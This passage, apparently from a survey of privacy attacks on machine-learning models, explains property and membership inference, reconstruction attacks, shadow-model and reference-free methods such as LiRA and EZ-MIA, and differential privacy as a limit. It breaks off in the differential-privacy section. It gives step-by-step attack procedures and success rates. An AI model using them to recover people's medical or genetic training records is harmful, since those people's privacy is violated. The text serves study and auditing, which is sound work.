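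Huang and colleagues also estimated how many of 50,000 conversations concerned three kinds of medical problem. They used only the generation attack, because it is hard to build a suitable outside dataset for several attributes at once. A real attacker would have the same difficulty. For Llama-3 in chat-completion mode, the error was 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (true share 5.1%), 1.8 for digestive disorders (12.7%) and 4.6 for childbirth (10.6%). Before fine-tuning, only 0.3% of the conversations Llama-3 generated were about childbirth. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had suppressed the subject, which would make the attack underestimate its share.

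A developer could try to hide the share by changing what the model generates. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) does this after fine-tuning, with two methods that developers normally use to make models follow human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rewards some of the texts the model generates during training more than others. The developer chooses a public target share, here 50%, and favours texts about women if the model generates too few female patients, or texts about men if it generates too many.

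On Llama-1 in chat-completion mode, the defence raised the generation attack's average error from 3.5 points to 17.4 with DPO and 13.6 with GRPO, compared with 13.0 for guessing. The quality of the model's medical answers barely changed. The word-frequency attack's error rose only from 3.3 points to 6.9 with DPO and 8.2 with GRPO, so an attacker with suitable outside data could still do better than guessing. The defence adjusts the share of women among the generated patients, but some words still carry information about the original share.

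The protection was also weaker for prompts that the developer had not used in the defence. On four such prompts, the generation attack's error was 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO. A second dataset, of medical calculations, is a less useful test because chat-completion attacks on it were only slightly better than guessing even without a defence.

The attackers in these tests trained shadow models on data with different shares of women, but the paper doesn't describe any attacker who also aligned the shadow models the way the developer aligned the target. Attacks were much more successful in several of Suri and colleagues' experiments when the attacker copied the defence, and the same might be true here. Alignment also can't hide the share of women from someone with a random sample of the training conversations, who can estimate it without using the model by counting the female patients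 in the sample.

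## How many reference records a membership attack needs in theory

In property inference, the attacker trains shadow models on population records because it has no random sample of the training data. A membership attacker has the exact record it is testing, but it also needs population records. A genome may resemble the average genome of a study's patients because it belongs to one of them, or only because human genomes are similar. To tell these cases apart, the attacker has to know what is normal in the population. Both adversaries in the model of averages knew the population mean exactly. An attacker who has to learn about the population from reference records may need only one, or many times more than the owner trained on.

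### Exact averages of genetic data

In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues trace public awareness of the problem to a 2008 paper by Homer and colleagues. Homer and colleagues could tell whether a person was one of the patients in a study by comparing the person's DNA with the variant frequencies published for those patients and with the frequencies in the general population. Geneticists had not expected one person's contribution to remain detectable in a group average. In response to the paper, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to such statistics in the studies they fund.

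A year later, Sankararaman and colleagues described the attack as a choice between two hypotheses. The genome is a draw from the population frequencies if the person was not in the study, and approximately a draw from the published frequencies if the person was. Suppose that 30% of the population and 31% of the patients carry a variant. Carrying it is then 31/30 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and not carrying it is 69/70 times as likely. One variant provides almost no evidence, but the attacker multiplies the ratios for all the variants.

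The attacker doesn't know the population frequencies, so it uses the average of its reference records instead. With *n* people in the study, the attack succeeds when the numbers of variants and reference records are both of order *n* (*n* times some constant). With far fewer reference records, their average would be further from the population frequencies than the study's average is, so a difference between the two averages would reflect chance variation in the reference group more than in the study.

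### Noisy averages and a single reference record

An owner might distort the figures before publishing them. Let *ρ* be the ratio of the error added to each attribute to that attribute's spread across records. An average of *n* records has a sampling error of 1/√*n* on this scale, so the added error is the larger of the two when *ρ* is above 1/√*n*. Several of the papers instead use a bound on the error, written *α*, in the same role.

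In *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, Dwork and colleagues attack such figures with one reference record. Each of the *d* attributes is coded as +1 or −1. The attacker computes the inner product of the published vector *a* with the target record *x* and subtracts the inner product of *a* with the reference record *r*. The attacker labels the target a member if the difference exceeds √(8*d* ln(1/*δ*)), where *δ* is the false positive rate the attacker will accept.

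This limit on false positives holds no matter how the owner computed *a*. If the target was not in the training set, *x* and *r* are two independent draws from the same population, so they are equally likely to match *a*. The attacker can therefore set the threshold without shadow models or knowledge of the owner's method.

Members also score higher when the owner may distort the figures in any way within the error bound, though this is less obvious. The survey by Dwork and colleagues explains why with a thought experiment about one attribute. If every training record has the value +1, even an estimate that may be off by up to one half must be above +½. If every record has −1, it must be below −½. Changing the records from +1 to −1 one at a time therefore moves the published figure by more than 1 in total, or more than 1/*n* per record on average. Over *d* attributes, a record's effects add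 up to about *d*/*n*, while the random fluctuation of the score grows only as √*d*. The combined effect becomes detectable once *d* is of order *n*², or about 100 million attributes for 10,000 training records.

The full proof also requires that the owner be unsure of the population mean. An owner who knew the mean could publish it instead of an average of the data, giving accurate figures that reveal nothing about who was in the training set.

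### Exchanging reference records for attributes

With more reference records, an attacker can succeed with fewer attributes. Dwork and colleagues' second attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sets one reference record, *r*, aside.
2. The attacker averages the other *m* reference records to estimate the population mean.
3. The attacker subtracts this estimate from the published vector and limits every difference to between −2*ρ* and 2*ρ*.
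4. The attacker takes the inner product of the result with *x* − *r* and compares it with a threshold.

The subtraction removes the part of the published vector that reflects the whole population. That part carries no information about membership, but it makes the inner product fluctuate.

A short calculation shows how many reference records are worth having. Suppose that the attributes are independent and have variance 1, and leave out the limit in step 3. Members then score *d*/*n* on average and non-members 0, as in the model of averages. The differences from step 3 have variance 1/*n* + *ρ*² + 1/*m* in each attribute, from the owner's sampling error, the added error and the attacker's own sampling error. Each attribute of *x* − *r* has variance 2. Dividing the expected score by its standard deviation gives

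signal-to-noise ratio = √(*d* / (2(*n* + *n*²*ρ*² + *n*²/*m*))).

The attack therefore works when *d* is at least of order *n* + *n*²*ρ*² + *n*²/*m*. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman prove in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that any attack that works for every population mean needs at least this many attributes, up to constant factors.

Only the last term depends on the reference records. It stops mattering once *m* reaches about *n* or 1/*ρ*², whichever is smaller, because the attacker gains little from knowing the population mean more precisely than the owner has published it. With *n* = 10,000 and *ρ* = 0.1, the first two terms come to about 1 million attributes. The last term adds 100 million with one reference record, 1 million with 100 records, and only 10,000 with 10,000 records. About 100 reference records therefore bring the attacker close to one who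 knows the mean exactly.

The number of members an attack can find depends on how the owner introduced the error. An owner who publishes the exact average of 100 records chosen at random from 10,000 introduces an error of about 0.1. The published average then doesn't depend on the other 9,900 records, so no attack can detect them. Dwork and colleagues' attack is guaranteed to find a number of members of order 1/*ρ*², so up to a constant factor its guarantee is the best possible against every owner. If the owner instead adds noise to the average of all the records, each record has the same weight and the attacker may be able to detect any of them.

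### When the attacker does not know the covariance

In all of these attacks, the attributes are independent, and the attacker uses its reference records only to estimate a mean. Real attributes are often related. For example, neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together, and people of the same ancestry share many variants. The covariance matrix Σ records the variance of each attribute and the covariance of each pair. Gaucher and colleagues distinguish robustness to noise in the published figures from robustness to the attacker's uncertainty about the population. Dwork and colleagues' attack is robust to almost any noise, but its guarantee on false positives relies on independent attributes.

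Haghifam and colleagues (FOCS 2026) study records drawn from a normal distribution and an attacker who knows neither its mean *c* nor its covariance Σ. The owner publishes the average of the records plus noise with covariance *ρ*²Σ, so in every direction the standard deviation of the noise is *ρ* times that of the records. A direction is a weighted combination of attributes, such as a combination of genetic variants that differs between ancestries.

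An attacker who knew *c* and Σ would use the most powerful test, which labels *x* a member when

(*x* − *c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *c*)

exceeds a constant times *d*/*n*. Without Σ⁻¹, this is the inner product from the model of averages. The inverse covariance divides the contribution of each direction by the variance in that direction, which has the same effect as the whitening step in Abascal and colleagues' attack on embeddings. With it, the attacker again succeeds once *d* is of order *n* + *n*²*ρ*², and no attack succeeds with far fewer attributes.

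An example with *n* = 10,000, *ρ* = 0.1 and 4 million attributes shows what happens without the correction. The variance is 1 in most directions but 4 million in 100 of them. By the paper's formulas for the mean and variance of the scores, the optimal test has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.0, or an AUC of about 0.92 if the scores are roughly normal. The plain inner product has a ratio of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.503. Almost all of the inner product's value comes from the 100 high-variance directions, where a non-member can easily deviate from the mean in the same way as the published average by chance. An attacker who knew which 100 directions these were could ignore them and lose almost nothing.

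Learning them takes a lot of data. By the main theorem, any attack that works for all such populations needs at least on the order of *n* + *n*²*ρ*² reference records. This bound holds even for an attack that labels 51% of members and 49% of non-members as members, so it also applies at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. The table gives the requirements for 10,000 training records, ignoring constant factors and assuming the data have just enough attributes for a fully informed attacker to succeed.

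| Added error *ρ* | Attributes | Reference records, covariance known | Reference records, covariance unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 25 million | 4 | 25 million |

At *ρ* = 0.1, an attacker who has to learn the covariance needs about a hundred times as many records as the owner used, and ten thousand times as many as an attacker who knows it. Added error reduces the number of reference records needed by the attacker who knows the covariance, because fewer are enough to estimate the mean. It increases the number needed by the attacker who doesn't, because detecting a member then takes more attributes, and this attacker has to learn how they all vary together.

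Extra attributes do not help an attacker who does not know the covariance either. In this example, that attacker needs at least a million reference records however many attributes there are, whereas an attacker who knows the covariance needs only one record if there are 100 million attributes.

### Why hidden directions defeat the attacker

The obvious approach is to estimate Σ from the reference records and invert the estimate, which takes about as many records as there are attributes. The test uses only a single number computed from Σ⁻¹, but Haghifam and colleagues show that estimating even a number of this kind to within 50% can take a number of records of order *d*. Neither result rules out a cleverer attack that needs fewer records, so their proof of the theorem covers every possible attack.

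They consider populations like the one in the example, with variance 1 in most directions and a very high variance in *k* others, which are chosen at random. Each reference record is a mixture of all the high-variance directions, so *m* records can reveal at most *m* of them. If *k* is larger than *m*, some remain hidden. The proof then has three steps:

1. **Help the attacker.** For every reference record, the attacker also learns which part of it lies in the high-variance directions. It now knows *m* high-variance directions and *m* ordinary ones. The remaining *k* − *m* high-variance directions could still lie anywhere in the other *d* − 2*m* dimensions.
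2. **Limit what the known directions reveal.** Within the 2*m* directions it knows, the attacker can run the optimal test. But this is an attack with only 2*m* attributes, and it fails unless *m* is of order *n* + *n*²*ρ*².
3. **Show that the rest reveals almost nothing.** In the remaining dimensions, the attacker has no way to tell one direction from another. All it can use are the length of the target record, the length of the published vector and their inner product. The hidden directions make all three fluctuate so much that members and non-members look alike.

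The second step explains why the number of reference records in the theorem equals the number of attributes that a fully informed attacker needs. Each reference record lets the attacker safely use about two more directions, and the attacker needs roughly *n* + *n*²*ρ*² directions to detect a member.

A simple attack shows that the bound is tight when *d* is close to this minimum. The attacker uses about *d* reference records to estimate the covariance, about min(*n*, 1/*ρ*²) to estimate the mean, and one to compare with the target, as in Dwork and colleagues' attack. When *d* is much larger, this attack needs far more records than the theorem requires, and it is not known whether another attack could use fewer.

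### Using the population in the threshold or in the score

An attacker can use its knowledge of the population both in the target's score and in the threshold that the score has to pass. Haghifam and colleagues distinguish tests that use it in both from tests that use it only in the threshold:

- **Threshold-only test:** score(*x*, *a*) ≥ threshold(*x*, population)
- **Population-dependent test:** score(*x*, *a*, population) ≥ threshold(*x*, population)

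Most of the usual attacks on neural networks are of the first kind. For example, the attacker might use the model's loss on the target as the score, then train shadow models on reference records to find out how low the loss has to be to suggest membership.

For such a test, reference records beyond order *n* add almost nothing. To set a threshold with a chosen false positive rate, such as 5%, the attacker needs to know how the target would score if it were not in the training set. The attacker can find out by drawing *n* reference records, repeating the owner's computation on them and scoring the target against the result. The number of repetitions needed to locate the threshold well enough does not grow with *n*. In practice, attackers train their shadow models on overlapping selections and may need only 2*n* records in total. Further records make the threshold slightly more precise but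 do not change the score, so an attacker with order *n* records does about as well as one who knows the population completely.

A population-dependent test can keep improving with more reference records, because they change the score itself. In the example with 100 high-variance directions, the plain inner product has an AUC of 0.503, and no choice of threshold makes it a good test. An attacker with several million reference records could estimate Σ⁻¹, include it in the score and approach an AUC of 0.92. The optimal test's threshold is a constant times *d*/*n* and does not depend on the population, so in this problem knowledge of the population is useful only in the score.

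Threshold-only tests are optimal in some other settings, and there is no proof that they are far from optimal on neural networks. Haghifam and colleagues suggest that attacks based on the curvature of the training loss might make better use of the population, but say these attacks would do poorly on mean estimation itself because the curvature there does not depend on the data. If better scores exist for real models, audits that rely on threshold-only tests may underestimate the risk.

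### What the lower bound covers

The theorem is about publishing the mean of normally distributed data. Mean estimation is a standard test case for theories of membership inference and a special case of many learning problems, but the theorem does not give the number of reference records needed to attack an image classifier or a language model.

The theorem's bound also applies only to attacks that must work for every population. For any single population, an attack with the right Σ built in needs very few reference records. An attacker who already knows how the attributes are related, for example from published tables of correlations between genetic variants, may therefore need far fewer than the theorem suggests.

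The theorem also does not describe a publishing method that is hard to attack. In the proof, the noise has the same covariance as the data, so the owner's method changes with the population. Haghifam and colleagues show that no single attack succeeds with few reference records against all these pairs of population and method, but they leave open whether one fixed method could be hard to attack across all populations. Even an owner who used noise with the data's covariance would remain exposed to anyone with enough reference records.

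The figure of a million records illustrates how the requirement grows, but the proof does not guarantee it for a data set of this size. The proof's only explicit constants assume that *n* + *n*²*ρ*² is at least 10¹⁹, and they rule out only attackers whose number of reference records is less than about six millionths of *n* + *n*²*ρ*². Haghifam and colleagues did not try to improve these constants.

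### From membership inference to reconstruction

An attacker who knows the population well enough may not need a target record at all. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has to produce training records rather than recognise them. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, show how to turn a membership test into such an attack when the attacker is allowed to design the data distribution:

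1. The attacker draws *n*²/*δ* candidate records, where *δ* is a small probability of failure.
2. The owner's *n* training records are random draws from these candidates.
3. The attacker runs the membership test on every candidate and outputs those it labels as members.

With *n* = 10,000 training records and *δ* = 0.01, there are 10 billion candidates. To keep the expected number of false alarms across the whole list to about 0.01, the false positive rate must be of order *δ*²/*n*², here about one in a trillion. If the test also detects a fraction *q* of the training records, the attacker recovers about *qn* of them and, with high probability, outputs nothing else.

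An attacker cannot test every candidate when there are exponentially many possible records. Levi and Dagan therefore construct a distribution with a manageable number of categories, each containing a very large number of records. The attacker uses the trained model to infer one likely record per category and tests only that record. Levi and Dagan apply this to a learning problem in which the model owner estimates the direction of a mean. They prove that every sufficiently accurate learning algorithm for this problem has some distribution on which the attacker recovers a constant fraction of the training records.

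In the main version of this result, the attacker knows the mean of the distribution exactly. Levi and Dagan then show that the attacker can use samples instead. The attacker estimates the mean from one set of fresh records and learns the attribute values that are fixed within each category from a second set, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The number of samples grows only polynomially with *n*, *d* and 1/*δ*, but it is still very large. The theorem requires *d* to be at least of order *n*⁸, and estimating the mean takes on the order of *n*² · *d*^(1/4) samples, which is therefore at least of order *n*⁴. For only 100 training records, this means about 10¹⁶ attributes and 100 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Levi and Dagan did not try to minimise the number of samples, and they do not prove that an attacker needs this many.

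This attacker avoids the difficulty in Haghifam and colleagues' theorem because it chose how the attributes are related and only has to learn the mean and the fixed values. It must also be free to choose a different distribution for each learning algorithm. If the distribution were fixed and public, the owner could check whether the training data fitted it and, if so, output the best answer for that distribution without using the data further. That answer would be accurate and reveal almost nothing about the training records, as with the owner who knows the population mean and publishes it.

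## What reference data attacks on trained models use

The theorems on averages give the number of reference records an attacker needs. Against neural networks, the kind of records matters at least as much as the number. Some attacks rely on records whose membership the attacker already knows, while others use records from the same population, known non-members, synthetic substitutes or no reference records at all. Attacks are usually less accurate without the better data, although a better score can recover part of the lost accuracy.

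### Known members and non-members

An attacker might already know some members, perhaps from a partial leak, and some non-members. The simplest way to use these labelled records is to choose a threshold for the model's loss, but even the best threshold achieves little. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Carlini and colleagues used the true membership labels to find the best threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, and the loss attack identified no members. No single threshold works for every photograph, because some have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them.

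Labelled records can also train a classifier. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier from an earlier attack, DIBA, on fifteen language models that had learned from larger ones. It compared each model's answers before and after that model learned from the larger one. Trained on about 820 labelled records at a time, it averaged an AUC of only 0.54. DIBA was built for a different kind of training, which may partly explain the low score. Lu and colleagues' own attack averaged 0.875 on the same models without any labelled records. It used eight extra models to estimate how each record would have scored if the target had not trained on it.

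### Shadow models trained on similar records

Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models in 2017. Their attacker trains these models on records from the same population as the target's training set, then uses their outputs to train a classifier to distinguish members from non-members. Song and Shmatikov's later test for text generators also trains a classifier on shadow model outputs.

This classifier still treats all records in a class alike. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), from 2021, calibrates the score for each record separately:

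1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random selections of data, half of them with the target record (*in* models) and half without it (*out* models).
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability *p* it gives to the record's correct label and computes log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is roughly normally distributed.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from the *in* models and another to those from the *out* models.
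4. The attacker computes the same score on the target model and divides its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second.

Suppose the *in* models average 5 on a photograph and the *out* models average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A target score of 4.5 is about 20 times as likely if the target trained on the photograph as if it did not. For an easier photograph, the *out* models might average 4.5, and the same score would be no evidence of membership.

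Carlini and colleagues compared Shokri and colleagues' attack with LiRA, using 256 shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Shokri and colleagues' attack found 0.3% of the members on CIFAR-10, and LiRA found 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 1.6% and 27.6%. Both attackers had the same data, so LiRA's improvement came entirely from using it better.

### Shadow models without the target record

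An attacker must know the target record before it can train *in* models. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls such an attacker adaptive. A non-adaptive attacker trains its shadow models first and can then test any record. It has only *out* models, which were not trained on the record, so the offline version of LiRA estimates how often such a model would score as high on the record as the target model does.

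In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this lowered the TPR at 0.1% FPR only slightly, from 8.4% to 7.1%. In another experiment, they removed all overlap between the shadow models' training data and the target's, and found no further drop.

In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss. They trained a target ResNet50 on about half of a pool of 20,000 images. The adaptive attacker trained shadow models on subsets of that pool, while the non-adaptive attacker used other images from the same collection. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

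| Attack | Attacker's data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | The pool, including the target records | 2.6% | 18.0% |
| Imitative attack | The pool, including the target records | 3.6% | 19.8% |
| LiRA, offline | Other images | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Proxy attack | Other images | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Imitative attack | Other images | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| Loss threshold | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attacker here could train *in* models, and its pool contained the target's entire training set. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages. The loss probably also depends on the network, since offline LiRA found 15.2% of the members on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet121 instead of a ResNet50.

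In the proxy attack, the attacker tries to make up for the missing *in* models by using records from its own data that resemble the target, such as images of the same class. The scores that shadow models give these records after training on them are used in place of the target's *in* scores. On CIFAR-100, choosing the ten most similar images worked better than using the whole class, but on the handwritten digits of MNIST it made little difference.

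The imitative attack also learns from the target model, which ordinary shadow models ignore:

1. The attacker trains an *out* model on its own data to reproduce the target's output probabilities.
2. The attacker trains this model further on selected records of its own, using their true labels, to produce an *in* model.
3. The attacker repeats this ten times. To test a record, it checks whether the target's score is closer to the average of the *out* models on that record or to the average of the *in* models on similar records.

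Without the target records, the imitative attacker did almost as well on CIFAR-10 but lost more than half of its TPR on CIFAR-100. The non-adaptive version took 13 hours on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100, compared with 285 for LiRA.

An adaptive attacker can improve its results by treating its most confident guesses as known members and non-members. In the cascading attack of Du, Li and colleagues, the attacker first runs LiRA on all the target records to get these guesses. It then trains new shadow models on data that includes the apparent members and excludes the apparent non-members, and tests the remaining records again. This works because the model's response to one record can depend on whether another was in the training set. For example, if a very similar image was in the training set, high confidence on the target image is weaker evidence that the target image was there too.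 On MNIST, the attacker found 1.2% of the members at an FPR of 0.1% when it tested each record alone, and 2.1% when it tested all 60,000 together.

### Known non-members only

Training even a few shadow models may take too much compute when the target model is large. Bertran and colleagues' 2023 quantile regression attack instead uses known non-members and a small auxiliary model. The attacker scores the non-members on the target model, then trains the auxiliary model to predict, from a record's content, the score that only a chosen share of similar non-members, such as 0.1%, would exceed. The attacker labels a record a member if its score is above that prediction.

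*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes the method's reported results as competitive with LiRA at low false positive rates. The method still needs many non-members to learn a threshold that so few of them exceed. Only about ten in 10,000 non-members exceed the 0.1% threshold, so the auxiliary model has to generalise from very few examples.

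Rita and colleagues' attack needs no auxiliary model. For each target image, the attacker finds the most similar images of the same class in the test set, which the developer did not train on. The attacker scores these neighbours on the target model and uses the mean and variance of their scores in place of those from LiRA's *out* models. If the target image scores far above its neighbours, the attacker labels it a member.

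Neighbours must be similar to the target, but not too similar. A network that memorised a photograph also gives high scores to slightly altered copies of it, which makes the photograph's own score look normal. Test images avoid this problem because they are separate photographs, but some targets have no close match among them. Rita and colleagues therefore also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make altered versions of each target. In another variant, they scored the neighbours on a copy of the network saved early in training, before it had memorised much. A developer auditing its own model has such copies, but an outsider usually does not.

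The next table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for the generated neighbours scored on an early copy, for offline LiRA, and for a single loss threshold for all records. RelaxLoss is a defence that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

| Data and training method | Single threshold | Generated neighbours | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
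| CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, differential privacy | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |

An attacker who replaces shadow models with neighbours loses little against undefended models, but much more when the developer used a defence. Calibrating on neighbours can also hurt. Rita and colleagues write that their attack outperformed the single threshold in every setting, but it did slightly worse on undefended CIFAR-100 models, where it found only 74.9% of the members when it used ordinary test images as neighbours and no early copy.

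These rates do not apply to ordinary records. Rita and colleagues gave every target image a wrong label to make the networks memorise it. A network that has not trained on such an image will rarely predict its wrong label, so members stand out, which is why a single threshold found 23.4% of the members here and none in Carlini and colleagues' experiment. Rita and colleagues also reported the best of 36 settings for the image generator and chose the early copy that revealed the most. An attacker would have to make both choices without knowing which images were members.

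### Synthetic records and other datasets

The generated neighbours replace records that an attacker would otherwise have to collect. An attacker can also train reference models on generated records, or on a public dataset about the same subject. Lu and colleagues tested both kinds of reference model against models trained by on-policy distillation, in which a small student model generates its own answer to a problem. A larger teacher model, which also receives a reference answer, computes probabilities for each next token, and the student learns to match them. A record consists of a problem and its reference answer, although the student never receives the reference answer.

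Lu and colleagues' attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains eight reference models by the same procedure on other records.
2. The attacker gives the target model the problem and the reference answer, and samples eight new answers.
3. For each token of these answers, the attacker takes the target's log-probability and subtracts the highest log-probability that any of the reference models gives it.
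4. The attacker averages the differences, counting positive ones in full and negative ones at 4% of their value.

The low weight on negative differences corrects for records on which models disagree widely. A target that has not trained on such a record will exceed all eight reference models more often by chance, but it will also fall further below them at other tokens.

In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained the reference models on records from the same collection as the target's training records. They then replaced the reference models' records with DeepMath-103K, a public set of mathematics problems, and attacked the same five mathematics models.

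| Target model | AUC, same collection | AUC, DeepMath | TPR at 1% FPR, same collection | TPR at 1% FPR, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.91 | 0.74 | 48% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 58% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 21% | 12% |

With less suitable data, the average AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.78, and the average TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 45% to 20%. The attacker made fewer than half as many confident identifications, but the attack still worked on every model.

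For the synthetic version, a larger language model wrote new problems and answers modelled on the target records, without labels showing which were members. Attacks using reference models trained on this data were effective in mathematics and medicine but weaker on programming problems. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because it is harder to imitate both what a programming problem requires and how its solution is structured. The attacker also needs the target records to generate the data, so it cannot train the reference models before it has those records.

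Attacks on image classifiers show a similar drop in performance. Carlini and colleagues attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 using shadow models trained on ImageNet images of the same ten classes. Compared with matching data, the TPR at low FPRs fell but the AUC, surprisingly, was much higher. They did not explain the increase. The proxy and imitative attacks also lost accuracy in this test, especially at an FPR of 0.1%.

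### No reference records

As in user inference, an attacker can often compare a fine-tuned language model with the public model the developer started from. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use it in an attack called EZ-MIA, which needs no reference records to compute its score and trains no models:

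1. The attacker runs the text through the fine-tuned model and the original one.
2. The attacker keeps only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong.
3. At each of these positions, the attacker computes how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the true token.
4. The attacker divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases.

If fine-tuning raised the log-probability by 0.6 and 0.3 at two positions and lowered it by 0.3 at a third, the score is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The attack ignores correct predictions because both models usually give those tokens a high probability. When the model predicts the wrong token, an increase in the true token's probability is a better sign that the model trained on the text.

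In a test on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, a better membership score improved detection more than extra reference data did. EZ-MIA, which uses the better score, found 66.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. An earlier attack, SPV-MIA, found 17.5%, although it prompts the target model for text and trains a reference model on that text.

The result depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. On news articles from the XSum collection, the TPR at 1% FPR was 82.6% when the developer updated all of GPT-2's weights and 1.5% when it trained only LoRA's added weights. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%.

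EZ-MIA also failed on the distilled models in *Leaky Students*, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. It scores the reference answer, which those models did not learn to reproduce. Scoring new answers from the target would not have been enough. On one mathematics model, Lu and colleagues compared the target's probabilities for such answers with the original model's and got an AUC of 0.51. The AUC rose to 0.85 when they instead used the average of the eight trained reference models. Comparing with the original model shows what training changed, but not which of those changes would have happened without the record, so attacking the distilled models required reference data.

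EZ-MIA computes its score without reference records, but setting a threshold for a chosen FPR still requires known non-members, as it did for the attacks on shared networks. Ilić and colleagues had 10,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to ten false positives.

### When non-members differ from members

Known non-members are often easy to find, because anything published after a developer collected its training data is a non-member. But this material differs from the members in date, and often in subject and vocabulary. An attack may therefore appear to detect membership when it is only detecting these differences.

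Suppose 40% of the members mention the year 2021, but only 1% of the non-members do, because the non-members are all more recent. A rule that labels every text containing "2021" as a member has a TPR of 40% at an FPR of 1% without using the model. If the non-members came from the same period as the members, 40% of them would also mention the year, and the rule would be useless.

Ilić and colleagues, citing Duan and colleagues from 2024, write that membership attacks on large pretrained language models are often ineffective, and that apparent successes often come from differences between the member and non-member texts. These models train on enormous collections and process most texts only a few times, so they memorise less of each one. Fine-tuned models usually train on far less data, often several times over, so high success rates on them are more plausible, but the members and non-members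 still have to be comparable.

The same problem can make a threshold unreliable. Suppose the attacker sets the threshold for an FPR of 1% on recent articles, and older non-members score one standard deviation higher because the model is better at predicting text about their subjects. If the scores are normally distributed, the FPR on older articles is about 9%.

An auditor can check for a mismatch between members and non-members by trying to separate them without the target model, for example with a classifier that sees only the texts. If this works, a high AUC from the attack is not good evidence of membership. The auditor can also run the attack on a model that trained on neither group. Any AUC clearly above 0.5 must then come from differences between the two groups' records.

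*Leaky Students* shows why such checks are useful even after careful matching. Lu and colleagues balanced the member and non-member programming problems by source, length, difficulty and format. Yet a simple score, the loss on the reference answer divided by its compressed length, had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.62 on all five programming models. With 512 records in each group, chance alone rarely moves the AUC more than 0.04 from 0.5. The similar values across five different models suggest, but don't prove, that the member and non-member texts still differed. The same score had an AUC close to 0.5 in mathematics and medicine. At an FPR of 1%, it was no better than guessing on any of the programming models.

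The most reliable remedy is to choose the training records at random. Rita and colleagues trained 64 models and put each of 500 target images in the training data of a random half of them. Every image was therefore a member for some models and a non-member for others, so its subject or age could not favour the attack on average. With a single model, a random split still leaves only chance differences between members and non-members.

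An outsider cannot randomise training data after a developer has used it, but a publisher can prepare in advance. The publisher writes 100 versions of a passage that differ only in a random detail, publishes one and keeps the rest secret. If the model did not train on the published version, each version is equally likely to score highest, so the published one comes first 1% of the time. These versions are comparable by design, whereas an auditor who relies on control sources has to assume that they are comparable.

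## Differential privacy and the attacker who knows every record but one

An attack that fails today may succeed with better reference data or a better score, so a failed attack doesn't prove a model is safe. Differential privacy limits all attacks, including those nobody has thought of yet. The developer adds randomness to training and proves that no single record can change the probability of any outcome by much. The proof assumes nothing about what the attacker knows, so it covers even an attacker who holds every training record except the one in question.

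### The limit on membership inference

Let *A*(*S*) be the model that a randomised training algorithm *A* produces from a dataset *S*. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *S* and *S*′ and every set *R* of possible models,

Pr[*A*(*S*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*S*′) ∈ *R*] + δ.

When ε is small, the two datasets produce almost the same distribution of models. The term δ allows a small extra chance of failure, and developers usually set it below 1/*n* for *n* training records.

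Suppose that *S* contains the target record and *S*′ does not, and let *R* be all the models on which the attacker would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the TPR and the probability on the right is the FPR, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

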